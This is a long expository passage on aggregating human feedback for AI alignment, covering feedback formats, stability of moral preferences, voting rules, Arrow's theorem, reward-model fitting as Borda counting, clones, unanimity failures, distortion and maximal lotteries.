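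Whoever writes the list of options can also change the outcome by splitting one option into several. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. The Chinese restaurant has two floors, and someone lists them as separate options. Each floor then gets 26% of the first choices, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Some voting rules prevent this, but plurality voting, which counts only first choices, doesn't. A list of chatbot replies could easily contain three versions of one answer and only one of another.

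People could instead write the reply they would like to see. The developer would then no longer control the list, at least for that prompt. But this method favours people who write easily, and the developer still has to work out what their replies imply for other prompts.

A developer could also ask people how often the chatbot should give each reply. Conitzer and colleagues suspect that people would struggle to compare such mixtures. But people don't have to judge mixtures for the procedure to produce one. They could rank three individual replies, and a rule could turn the rankings into a mixture, or pick several replies for the chatbot to present as a list. Someone still has to decide whether the rule should produce one reply, a mixture or a list, and that choice will matter to anyone who thinks one of the replies is dangerous and should never appear.

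### Three tests for a feedback format

Conitzer and colleagues propose three tests for the form of feedback. People should find it natural to give, it should reveal their preferences and values, and developers should be able to use it to align a system. In their examples, comments in an open text box pass the first two tests, but developers could not use them for alignment with the methods available in 2024. Sorting replies alphabetically is natural, and a program could use the result, but it reveals nothing about the person's values. Developers could use a ranking of neural networks, but nobody could express their values by inspecting the networks' internal weights and ranking them.

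Language models may help comments pass the third test. Conitzer and colleagues suggest training a model to turn whatever a person writes into a numerical rating of each reply. People could then choose their own format, such as a comment, a partial ranking, or a rating "between 7 and 9". But the ratings would depend on the model's interpretation of what each person meant, so people should at least be able to see and correct their own.

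Asking people to compare two replies does well on all three tests when one reply is clearly better. It does less well on hard moral questions, because many forms don't let people say they can't decide. Conitzer and colleagues cite a study in which people became indecisive when asked about kidney allocation. If the form requires a choice, the data will record a preference that the person may not have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that survey answers shift dramatically when "I don't know" becomes an option.

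Raters can interpret the same word in different ways. If a developer asks for the more "helpful" reply, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Each could give the same answers every week, so checking for consistency won't reveal the problem. The developer has to find out how raters understood the word, and rewrite the question if they understood it differently. Otherwise, some of what looks like disagreement about values will be disagreement about what the word means.

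### What people do, want and think right

Baum's environmentalist, who drives fast, could give an engineer at least four different answers about speed. Her car's records might show that she drives at 80 miles per hour, which economists call her *revealed* preference. If asked how fast she wants to drive, she might say 65, which they call her *stated* preference. If asked to judge what default would be right for everyone, she might say 60. After a week of reading about emissions and talking to people who live by the road, she might give some other number, which would be her *idealised* preference.

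Baum notes that she may not be a hypocrite, since she might only think that other people should drive slower. He sees some reason to treat either the driving records or the questionnaire as showing her "true" view.

The argument for watching behaviour is that people can easily say they want to drive slowly, but doing it takes time. But people also do things they wish they didn't. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls this the *inversion problem*. In its example, a smart pantry detects that someone eats Doritos whenever they are available and infers that he prefers them, when he would rather eat something healthier. The chapter also mentions doctors, whose prescribing changes over the day as they tire. A system that learned equally from all their decisions would pick up the effects of their fatigue along with their medical judgment. The same could happen with paid raters, who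 also get tired.

The third kind of answer seems the most relevant to a rule that binds everyone. A patient waiting for a kidney presumably wants one, but that doesn't help the organ network decide who should come first. A rater asked which chatbot reply is "better" might answer for herself or for everyone, and no one can tell which from the data.

The way researchers measure a preference can greatly change the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity. Suppose the self-driving fleet's pollution will do $100 of damage in 50 years. An engineer should treat that as about $2,200 of damage today at a rate of −6%, about $23 at 3%, and nothing at an infinite rate. Some of this spread exists because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much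 of it to the methods. An engineer could therefore justify almost any default speed by choosing which study to rely on.

Baum considers letting designers choose whichever method they think gives the better result. He compares this to a "nudge", such as making organ donation the default while letting people opt out. It may work well, but it gives the ethical choice back to the designer. The designer could let each person choose the method, but many won't choose one, so the designer would still have to set a default.

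A car could at least show the environmentalist that her driving conflicts with her questionnaire answers and let her choose which it should follow. That would give her some control over how it interprets her, which neither method does alone. This would work for a setting that mainly affects her, but it is less suitable for the fleet's default, where the residents also have a claim.

### What people would want after reflection

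In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, an idea he called *coherent extrapolated volition*. Supporters hope this would remove contradictions within each person's preferences. The fast-driving environmentalist, for example, might settle on one speed if she thought it through.

Baum doubts that more reflection always gives better values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who believes that bringing people into existence can harm them but cannot benefit them, and concludes that nobody should have children. If everyone acted on this, humanity would die out. Baum assumes that Benatar didn't want this before he studied the question, and thinks the unreflective view was better, at least in this case.

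A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that one philosopher's career is a poor test. A better-informed Benatar would find any flaw in the argument, and if there is none, we may be wrong to call his earlier view better. This reply is fair, but it requires trusting the process even when its result looks terrible. Baum leaves open whether cases like Benatar's are typical or rare.

Designers would also have to choose the conditions for reflection. Yudkowsky wanted to know what people would think if they "had grown up farther together", because he expected other people's company to make them nicer. Baum replies that groups are also prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that philosophers have done much of their best work largely alone. Designers must also decide how long the imagined reflection lasts and what to do with any contradictions that remain. Two designers who started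 from the same people but made different choices could build systems that do different things.

Even if everyone agreed on the conditions, the result would still be a prediction, which can't replace a person's agreement. A more modest approach is to give real people information, time and others to talk to, and then ask them again. They will know less than Yudkowsky's imagined people, but they can explain why they changed their minds and object if someone misreports them.

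### Asking the same question again

Most surveys about AI and morality ask each question once. If people would answer differently the next day, it isn't clear what the survey has measured. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's answers change by asking them which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 of these choices per session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers designed three of these pairs to be easy and three to be divisive. They analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in a second.

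On the easy pairs, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on average. On the divisive pairs, they gave a different answer about 5–10% of the time in the first study and 12–14% in the second, according to the detailed results, though the abstract gives 10–18%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

In one pair of patients, the first would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 and had waited three. The patients also differed in other ways. Participants split 53% to 47%, and the average person gave their usual answer 86% of the time. If each answer is independent, a person with that average rate who is asked twice will give two different answers about 24% of the time.

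Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers. On that same pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds to give their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person put on each feature, and found that answers changed more often when the two patients were nearly equal by that person's own weights. This is somewhat reassuring, because recording the wrong choice misrepresents a person only slightly if she finds the two patients almost equally deserving.

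Inconsistency in people's answers can affect a collective decision if one side wavers more than the other. Suppose 53% of people favour patient A but choose A only 80% of the time when asked, while the 47% who favour patient B choose B 95% of the time. Patient A will get about 45% of the answers and lose.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session to predict what that person would choose in any pair. In the second study, models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than models of two different people, which agreed on 73–78% depending on the method. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from having only 60 answers per session, because even models of an artificial decision-maker that followed fixed rules agreed only 89% of the time.

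*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found similar results. It analysed responses from 404 people who each completed three to five valid sessions, on average about two days apart. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time. The 20% figure reflects more inconsistency than it seems to, because the "usual" answer is whichever one a person gave more often. Even someone who answered by flipping a coin six times would appear to depart from it only about 34% of the time.

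Keswani and colleagues also looked at how people changed from session to session. Nearly half the participants, 196 people, fell into two groups that tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Another 153 changed how much weight they gave to different features. The models the researchers trained for each person were wrong 16 percentage points more often for these 153 than for the most stable participants.

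People may have relied on fewer features because they were tired and wanted to finish, or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer should prefer their earlier answers in the first case and their later answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices can't show which happened. Interviews can sometimes help. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which also concerns kidneys, some participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents mattered after an interviewer asked for their reasons. Others said they needed more information before they could judge. The changes of mind look like learning, and a developer who averaged the earlier and later answers would lose the more considered view.

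These experiments lasted at most two weeks and asked laypeople to judge imaginary patients, so they can't show how doctors or patients would answer over several years. They also cover only one topic. Ghafouri and colleagues re-examined two datasets on chatbot replies, PRISM and PluriHarms. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had added only random noise, removing them would have moved the averages less in any one direction.

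Ghafouri and colleagues say a recorded answer might be one of four things: a guess by someone with no opinion, a preference made up on the spot, a result of how the question was worded or presented, or a preference the person really holds. They suggest excluding guesses or giving them less weight. They would interpret preferences made up on the spot with caution, since someone who picks the same reply in 75% of contexts does have a weak preference. A developer can tell the four kinds apart by repeating a question later, rewording it, or changing the order of the options.

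Excluding inconsistent people is also risky. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people who took more features into account were less consistent, so a filter that kept only the most consistent participants would favour those who judged patients by one or two facts and exclude some who had considered more. It would be safer to ask the inconsistent people again, or to count their answers as uncertain. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers who "correct" people's answers could abuse that power to remove inconvenient feedback, and developers could abuse a filter in the same way.

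A chatbot might also change the values it is supposed to learn. According to *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations shifted participants' moral values, and the shift was still there about two weeks later. Only 47 people, most of them young, completed the follow-up, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if the finding holds up, a company that surveys its users every year will partly be measuring its own influence on them.

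### What one comparison per person hides

Even an honest answer to "which of these is better?" doesn't show how much the person cares. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, confused one held by 60%. Applying that idea requires knowing how strong each preference is.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about assisted dying by setting out both sides (A) or by giving an opinion (B). In one group of 1,000 users, both replies are worth 3 to everyone. In another group, A is worth 3 to everyone, while B is worth 5 to half of them and 1 to the other half. The developer shows each person the two replies once and records which one they choose. People choose according to the formula used to fit reward models, so someone who values one reply 2 points more than the other has an 88% chance of picking it.

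In the indifferent group, about 500 people choose A. In the split group, about 440 of the 500 who prefer A choose it, and so do about 60 of the 500 who prefer B, for the same total of about 500. Asking a million people wouldn't help tell the groups apart, because both would still divide evenly.

The difference between the two groups matters to anyone who wants to avoid replies that half the users dislike. A and B both have an average value of 3 in each group. But suppose a developer multiplies people's values instead of averaging them, which favours replies that leave nobody badly off. In the split group, taking one person from each side, A gives 3 × 3 = 9 and B gives 5 × 1 = 5, so the developer will choose A. In the indifferent group, the products are equal. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a developer can't tell which reply to prefer from one comparison per person. How much welfare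 a group can lose when nobody knows the strength of people's preferences also depends on the aggregation rule.

Now suppose the developer asks everyone the same question twice, some days apart.

| | Indifferent group | Split group |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A both times | 250 | 395 |
| Choose B both times | 250 | 395 |
| Change their answer | 500 | 210 |

Asking the same question again separates the groups, because people with strong views usually repeat their answers and indifferent people have no reason to. In this example, a developer who filtered out inconsistent answers would lose the evidence that a group didn't care.

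This works only if people answer independently each time. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it to be consistent will seem to have a strong view. Repeating one question also fails to distinguish some populations. If 58% of a group had fixed views, divided evenly between A and B, and the other 42% were indifferent, the developer would get the same numbers as for the split group in the table.

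Asking each person about two different pairs can reveal more, provided the developer makes some assumptions about how preferences work. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) uses a model in which replies have known features and each person has a weight for each feature. Her preference for reply *x* over reply *y* is

$$u_\theta(x,y)=\theta\cdot\Phi(x,y)$$

where Φ(*x*, *y*) lists how the two replies differ and θ lists her weights. To get the total, we multiply each difference by its weight and add up the results. She chooses *x* if the total is positive and *y* if it is negative.

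Take two features, how religious a reply is and how blunt it is. In one town, half the people want religious replies, half want secular ones, and nobody minds bluntness, so their weights are (1, 0) or (−1, 0). In another town, people are split over bluntness and indifferent to religion, so their weights are (0, 1) or (0, −1). The developer has two pairs to show them:

- a religious, blunt reply against a secular, gentle one, with differences of (1, 1);
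- a religious, gentle reply against a secular, blunt one, with differences of (1, −1).

If each person sees only one pair, both towns divide evenly on both pairs, so the developer can't tell them apart. Showing each person both pairs reveals the difference. In the first town, someone with weights of (1, 0) gets a total of 1 for each pair and picks the religious reply twice, while her opponents pick the secular reply twice. In the second, someone with weights of (0, 1) gets 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second, so she picks one religious reply and one secular reply, as do her opponents. The developer can conclude that the first town is split over religion and the second is indifferent to it, without showing anyone a pair that differs only in religion.

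Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can identify the full distribution of such types under "mild structural conditions". Some of these are easy to meet, such as the condition that people's weights vary more than they do in these two towns, where everyone lines up exactly. It is harder to be sure that the developer has listed every feature that matters and that people add them up. If the blunt replies were also shorter, the developer might mistake a dispute about length for one about tone.

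The model in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* also scales everyone's weights to the same overall size, so it can show that a person cares more about religion than about bluntness, but not that she cares more about the whole subject than her neighbour does. Comparing people this way requires other evidence or a moral assumption, as in the proposal to weight votes by stakes.

Halpern and colleagues mention two other sources of information. In a related model, asking people to pick the best of three replies reveals nearly everything researchers want to know about the population, again under suitable conditions. Response times may also help, since the kidney studies suggest that people take longer over close decisions. But people can also take longer because they read slowly, or answer quickly because they are bored.

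Split populations are common enough that the extra questions are worthwhile. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) examined council elections in Glasgow, parliamentary elections in New South Wales and a survey on the 2017 French presidential election. Some candidates divided voters, with one camp ranking them near the top and the other near the bottom. The analysis included only people who ranked every candidate, so it may overstate how many voters had a definite view of each one.

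### Asking for reasons instead

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), object to relying on preferences in the first place. Keswani and colleagues cite the paper for the argument that values change, depend on context and are hard to reduce to numbers. They also cite its suggestion that people could describe the "evaluative concepts" behind their actions, meaning the reasons one thing seems better than another.

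Two raters might reject the same reply about assisted dying, one because it is cruel and the other because it is false. The data will show identical preferences, although the raters want different changes. Knowing their reasons would also help developers predict their views on questions they never saw. A developer who knows that a rater objects to cruelty can guess what she would think of a harsh reply about bankruptcy. This would be hard to guess from only her preference between two replies about assisted dying.

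I think the best reply is that reasons conflict too. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be honest and kind, but people disagree about what it should tell a frightened patient who asks about her chances.

Someone has to decide which reason counts for more in that case. If the developer decides, it takes back the power that consulting people was meant to share. If the people consulted decide, they are again expressing a preference, though a better-informed one. We can therefore treat preferences both as evidence of what people value and as their way of having a say when their values conflict, without assuming that everyone has a fixed score for every reply.

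This reply justifies asking people to choose, but not recording only their choice. Conitzer and colleagues describe a procedure in which raters rank responses and also say how well each one satisfies several principles from a fixed list. The system learns to score responses on each principle separately, then to combine the scores. It could distinguish the rater who objects to cruelty from the one who objects to falsehood, as long as whoever wrote the list included both.

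## How combining the answers decides the outcome

A developer that has asked suitable people clear questions still has to turn their answers into one decision. Reasonable aggregation rules can produce different decisions from the same answers, as Conitzer and colleagues show with an example of 23 voters and three alternatives. Their example is abstract, so here A stands for a chatbot that declines to discuss assisted dying, B for one that sets out both sides, and C for one that gives an opinion.

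| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

### Three rules and three winners

The Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second place. A has 8 first places and 4 second places, for 20 points. B has 9 and 6, for 24. C has 6 and 13, for 25. C wins, so the chatbot will give its opinion, even though that was the least common first choice.

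Instant runoff eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of those votes to the voter's next choice. C has the fewest, with 6, and is eliminated. Four of its voters prefer A and two prefer B, so A beats B by 12 to 11 and the chatbot declines to answer.

Ranked pairs starts from the majority in each two-way contest:

- A beats B by 12 to 11.
- B beats C by 13 to 10.
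- C beats A by 15 to 8.

These majorities form a *Condorcet cycle*, like the one among the three raters at the start, even though every voter's ranking is consistent. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A's over B. The other two give the order B, C, A, so the chatbot sets out both sides.

Nobody can defend any of these results as what the majority wanted. If the chatbot declines, 15 of the 23 would rather hear its opinion. If it gives an opinion, 13 would rather hear both sides, and if it sets out both sides, 12 would rather it declined. A developer who saw the rankings before choosing the rule could also get any of the three answers and still say it was chosen by vote.

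### Arrow's theorem

We might hope to find one rule that is clearly better than the others. Arrow's theorem limits how good such a rule can be. Suppose there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, and we want a rule that meets four conditions:

1. It works for every possible profile of rankings.
2. It always produces a complete collective ranking without cycles.
3. If everyone prefers X to Y, it ranks X above Y (*unanimity*).
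4. How it ranks X against Y depends only on how each voter ranks those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA).

Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all four are dictatorships, in which one voter's preferences always become the group's. A similar theorem covers rules that pick a winner without ranking the rest.

Deciding each pair by majority meets every condition except the second, because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count fails the fourth. Suppose two of the nine voters who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C. No one has changed their mind about B and C, but C drops to 23 points while B stays at 24, so the collective ranking of B and C reverses.

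Conitzer and colleagues mention that Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), whose subtitle refers to "fundamental limitations". The theorem can be used to argue that democratic alignment as a whole is impossible, because it needs a fair way to combine people's values, a fair way must meet Arrow's conditions, and only a dictatorship meets them.

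The argument's weak premise is that a fair rule must meet all four conditions. Conitzer and colleagues conclude instead, from the decades of research that followed Arrow, that we have to weaken IIA to avoid dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes. Once we do, many rules remain, including the three above. The argument would also imply that ordinary elections cannot be democratic, since voters rank candidates too, and few people draw that conclusion from Arrow's theorem.

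Without IIA, someone could change the choice between two alternatives by adding or removing a third. This risk matters more for a chatbot than for an election, because the developer produces the list of replies, often by having a language model write them. But IIA also requires a rule to disregard how people rank the other alternatives, which can be evidence of how strongly they feel about the two. Someone who puts five replies between X and Y probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks them next to each other.

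The theorem also assumes that people give only rankings. The vote weighted by stakes, described earlier, avoided cycles by using more information, but someone had to compare one person's stakes with another's. Democratic alignment is therefore still possible under the theorem, but every rule for combining rankings has drawbacks, and someone has to decide which to accept.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

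Fitting a reward model to people's comparisons also amounts to using a voting rule. The standard method, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, makes the recorded comparisons as probable as possible by choosing the scores *r*(*y*) that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=\sum \log\left(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\right)$$

The sum runs over all recorded comparisons, where *y*<sup>+</sup> is the reply the rater preferred and *y*<sup>−</sup> is the other one. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred reply scores 2 points lower.

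Halpern and colleagues state that, in an ideal case, the best-fitting scores under this method rank the replies by their Borda scores. In that case, the developer knows what share of the population prefers each reply to each other reply, and the model can give every reply any score. A reply's Borda score here is the probability that a random person prefers it to another reply drawn at random from those being compared. When every pair is equally common, this gives the same order as counting points.

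The proof compares how often each reply actually wins with how often the model predicts it will win. If a reply wins more often than predicted, raising its score reduces the loss. If it wins less often, lowering its score does. At the best fit, the two rates are equal for every reply:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right]$$

Here *z* is the randomly drawn rival. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of *r*(*y*) for every reply, so a reply with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

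Ernst Zermelo found this equation in 1929 while working out how to rank tournament players, assuming that the results followed the model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a version for RLHF that allows for raters who want different things. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the raters' answers but is missing from the model's input, such as a rater's identity.

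In their illustration, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, using feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of customers gain 1 point of value from other advice and nothing from grant advice, while 20% gain 10 points from grant advice and nothing from other advice. Grant advice is then worth 2 points on average and other advice 0.8, but other advice gets the higher reward because it wins 80% of the comparisons. The Borda score depends directly on how many people prefer something, and only indirectly on how much it matters to them.

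The rater's instructions can also be hidden context. In Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, raters chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A model trained on both combines the two standards without information about which one applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range can mean that the two standards conflict, as they often do when a user tries to trick a chatbot into helping with something dangerous. When the researchers marked down replies with uncertain scores, their model gave dangerous replies the higher score much less often.

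### When a compromise beats the majority's favourite

The choice of rule can matter even without a cycle. Suppose 100 annotators rank three replies to the question about assisted dying:

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Direct answer | Hedged answer | Refusal |
| 49 | Hedged answer | Refusal | Direct answer |

The hedged answer gets 149 Borda points, the direct answer 102 and the refusal 49. The reward model that best fits these preferences scores the hedged answer about 0.71 above the direct answer, and the direct answer about 0.80 above the refusal. It therefore predicts that 67% of people will choose the hedged answer over the direct one, but only 49% do. The hedged answer leads because everyone prefers it to the refusal, while only 51% prefer the direct answer to the refusal.

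The developer could instead replace the annotators' judgments on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems do this, treating the disagreement as noise. With the majority's choices, the direct answer wins both its contests, the hedged answer wins one and the refusal wins none. The *Copeland rule* ranks alternatives by the number of contests they win, so it puts the direct answer first. Replacing the judgments has therefore changed how the chatbot will answer.

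A good argument for Borda is that nobody ranks the hedged answer last, while 49 people rank the direct answer last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable replies over polarising ones. Borda's critics say this rewards blandness. The Copeland rule treats a lead of 51 to 49 the same as one of 100 to 0.

The Borda result also depends on the refusal, which is no annotator's first choice. If the developer removes it, the direct answer wins by 51 to 49. Even if the developer keeps it and draws the replies for comparison at random, the hedged answer has the higher Borda score only if refusals make up more than 2% of those replies. That share depends on how often the language model refused when it wrote the replies, not on what the annotators want.

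The chatbot's final behaviour also depends on how it behaved before training. Under the formula given earlier for training against a reward model, with β = 1, a chatbot that starts out giving all three replies equally often ends up giving the hedged answer 58% of the time, the direct answer 29% and the refusal 13%. If it starts out refusing 80% of the time and giving each of the others 10%, it still refuses 54% of the time after training, although every annotator prefers the hedged answer to a refusal. Training makes a reply more common relative to those below it in the Borda order, but the highest-ranked reply may not end up the most common.

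### Near-duplicate replies

Listing a restaurant's two floors as separate options changed the result of the plurality vote described earlier. Theorists call such nearly identical alternatives *clones*, and Conitzer and colleagues point out that clones also badly affect the Borda count.

Suppose a developer compares 100 replies to the question about assisted dying, of which one is a refusal and the rest are direct or hedged answers. Because refusals make up only 1% of the list, the direct answers score higher than the hedged ones. Adding two more refusals that reword the first raises their share to about 3%, which makes the hedged answers score higher, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the annotators' preferences.

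Ariel Procaccia and his coauthors devised a precise test for this problem, which Halpern and colleagues report. If we add a reply that is close enough to an existing one, the two should receive nearly the same reward, and the rewards of the existing replies should hardly change. Standard reward modelling fails this test even when it has unlimited data and can give each reply any score.

Procaccia and his coauthors also propose a solution. They represent each reply as a point in a space where similar replies are close together. A reply's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other reply, and each comparison counts in proportion to the weights of its two replies. Three almost identical refusals together then get roughly the weight that one would have alone. The proof assumes that people's preferences change gradually as replies become less similar, and it requires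 a small penalty on large rewards.

This makes the result stable, but it doesn't settle which result is right. In the example, the hedged answers still win if refusals have more than 2% of the total weight. The weight of refusals now depends on how much of the space they occupy, so whoever decides how to measure similarity can still affect the outcome.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one reply to another, the Borda count at least ranks the preferred reply higher. A real reward model may not. It has to score replies that no one has rated, so it can't score each reply independently. It uses the same parameters for all of them, which can make it rank one reply below another even when everyone prefers the first.

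*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear reward models, which score a reply by giving each of its features a weight and adding up the results. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and many similar ones. It holds even if the developer has everyone's complete ranking and each person's preferences are linear.

In a small example based on their construction, four replies differ in length and warmth, both measured relative to reply C. Two thirds of the raters like long replies and care three times as much about warmth as about length. The other third want short replies and don't care about warmth.

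| Reply | Length | Warmth | Value to two thirds | Value to one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.53 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers reply D, which is a little shorter and warmer than C. But the best-fitting weights are about 0.34 for length and 0.19 for warmth, so D gets a lower reward than C.

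The raters disagree about every pair except C and D. The replies in the disputed pairs differ a lot, so those pairs account for most of the loss and largely determine the weights. C and D are so similar that putting them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending a limited budget. Disagreement limits how large the reward differences can be before they add too much to the loss, so the fit assigns the larger differences to the comparisons where they reduce the loss most.

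A more flexible model may not solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that it can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. They also found that linear models regain unanimity if, roughly speaking, the pairs of replies differ in every direction equally often and by the same amount. Few datasets will meet this condition, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which replies to compare.

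Hundreds of raters rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy think the theorem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI. A reply could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward.

Ge and colleagues showed that any rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can violate unanimity if its result has to be linear. Sometimes no linear model agrees with every majority, so the rule has to go against one of them. Because the rule doesn't account for the size of each majority, it may override a unanimous choice instead of a 51% majority.

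Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that avoids the problem. It allows only rankings that a linear model can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. It fills the places from the top down, choosing for each place the reply with the most majority wins among those that can still go there. The rule works only if at least one such ranking exists, which they guarantee by assuming that a linear model can produce each person's own ranking.

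Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, looked for the problem in real rankings. The rankings came from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each group, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. In repeated trials, the researchers fitted one linear reward model to 500 of these small elections. Standard training reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. A method they designed to reduce such reversals lowered the figures to 0.44% and 1.72%.

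These figures describe how well each method fitted the rankings it was trained on, so they don't show which would do better on new statements. Groups of five also agree far more often than a large population would. The experiment does show that the problem isn't confined to specially constructed examples, though reversing about one unanimous preference in 45 is a modest failure. (Nasipuri and colleagues also found a mistake in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but it can be corrected without changing the theorem.)

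### How much welfare a rule can lose

Even if a model reproduces the voting rule perfectly, the rule may select a reply that benefits people less than another would have. Here are two ways the 100 annotators might value the replies on a scale from 0 to 1, both consistent with the rankings they gave.

| | Direct | Hedged | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First possibility* | | | |
| Value to the 51 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
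| Value to the 49 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| *Second possibility* | | | |
| Value to the 51 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Value to the 49 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Choosing the direct answer in the first case, or the hedged answer in the second, gives people a little over half the value they could have had. The rankings are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only rankings can choose the better reply both times.

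*Distortion* measures how bad this can get. It is based on the ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value of the policy the rule chose. Choosing the direct answer in the first case, for example, gives a ratio of about 1.9. The distortion is the largest this ratio can be across all sets of values consistent with the feedback.

Halpern and colleagues report bounds on distortion that Paul Gölz and his coauthors proved. The bounds apply when everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and people choose according to the formula used to fit reward models. Here, the formula uses the difference between a person's own values for the two replies, multiplied by η, which measures how decisive people are. Someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 will pick the better one 73% of the time if η is 1, and more than 99% of the time if η is 5.

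When there are at least three replies and nothing holds the chatbot near its starting point, the distortion of standard reward modelling grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². Surprisingly, feedback leads to worse results when people are more decisive. When they almost always pick the reply they like better, they rarely show the changes of mind that reveal a weak preference, so a slight preference looks the same as a strong one.

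Distortion measures the worst-case loss, and a typical loss may be much smaller. Using it also means assuming that the goal is a high average value and that a value of 1 means the same for everyone. Someone who thinks a chatbot should mainly avoid severe harm to a few users would want a different measure.

### Choosing by lottery

If majorities form a cycle, any single reply loses to some other reply. A rule can avoid picking one of them arbitrarily by giving each a probability instead. *Maximal lotteries*, which Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn later developed, do this by imagining a contest between lotteries. Each of two lotteries draws a reply, and a random person says which of the two they prefer. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it on average. In symbols, *p* is maximal if

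$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;y'\sim q}[M(y,y')]\geq 0$$

for every lottery *q*, where *M*(*y*, *y′*) is the share of people who prefer *y* minus the share who prefer *y′*.

In the profile of 23 voters, A (declining to answer) beats B (setting out both sides) by 1 vote, B beats C (giving an opinion) by 3, and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. Against a rival that always declines, the lottery loses by 1 vote when it draws B and wins by 7 when it draws C. It draws B seven times as often as C, so the losses and wins cancel out on average. The same is true against a rival that always gives one of the other two replies.

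*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to training a chatbot. The developer trains a model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, without first giving each reply a score. The chatbot then practises against versions of itself, looking for a policy whose replies hold up against those of any other policy:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here *P*(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer a reply from policy π to one from π′. For a single prompt with a fixed list of replies and no other constraints, the solution is a maximal lottery.

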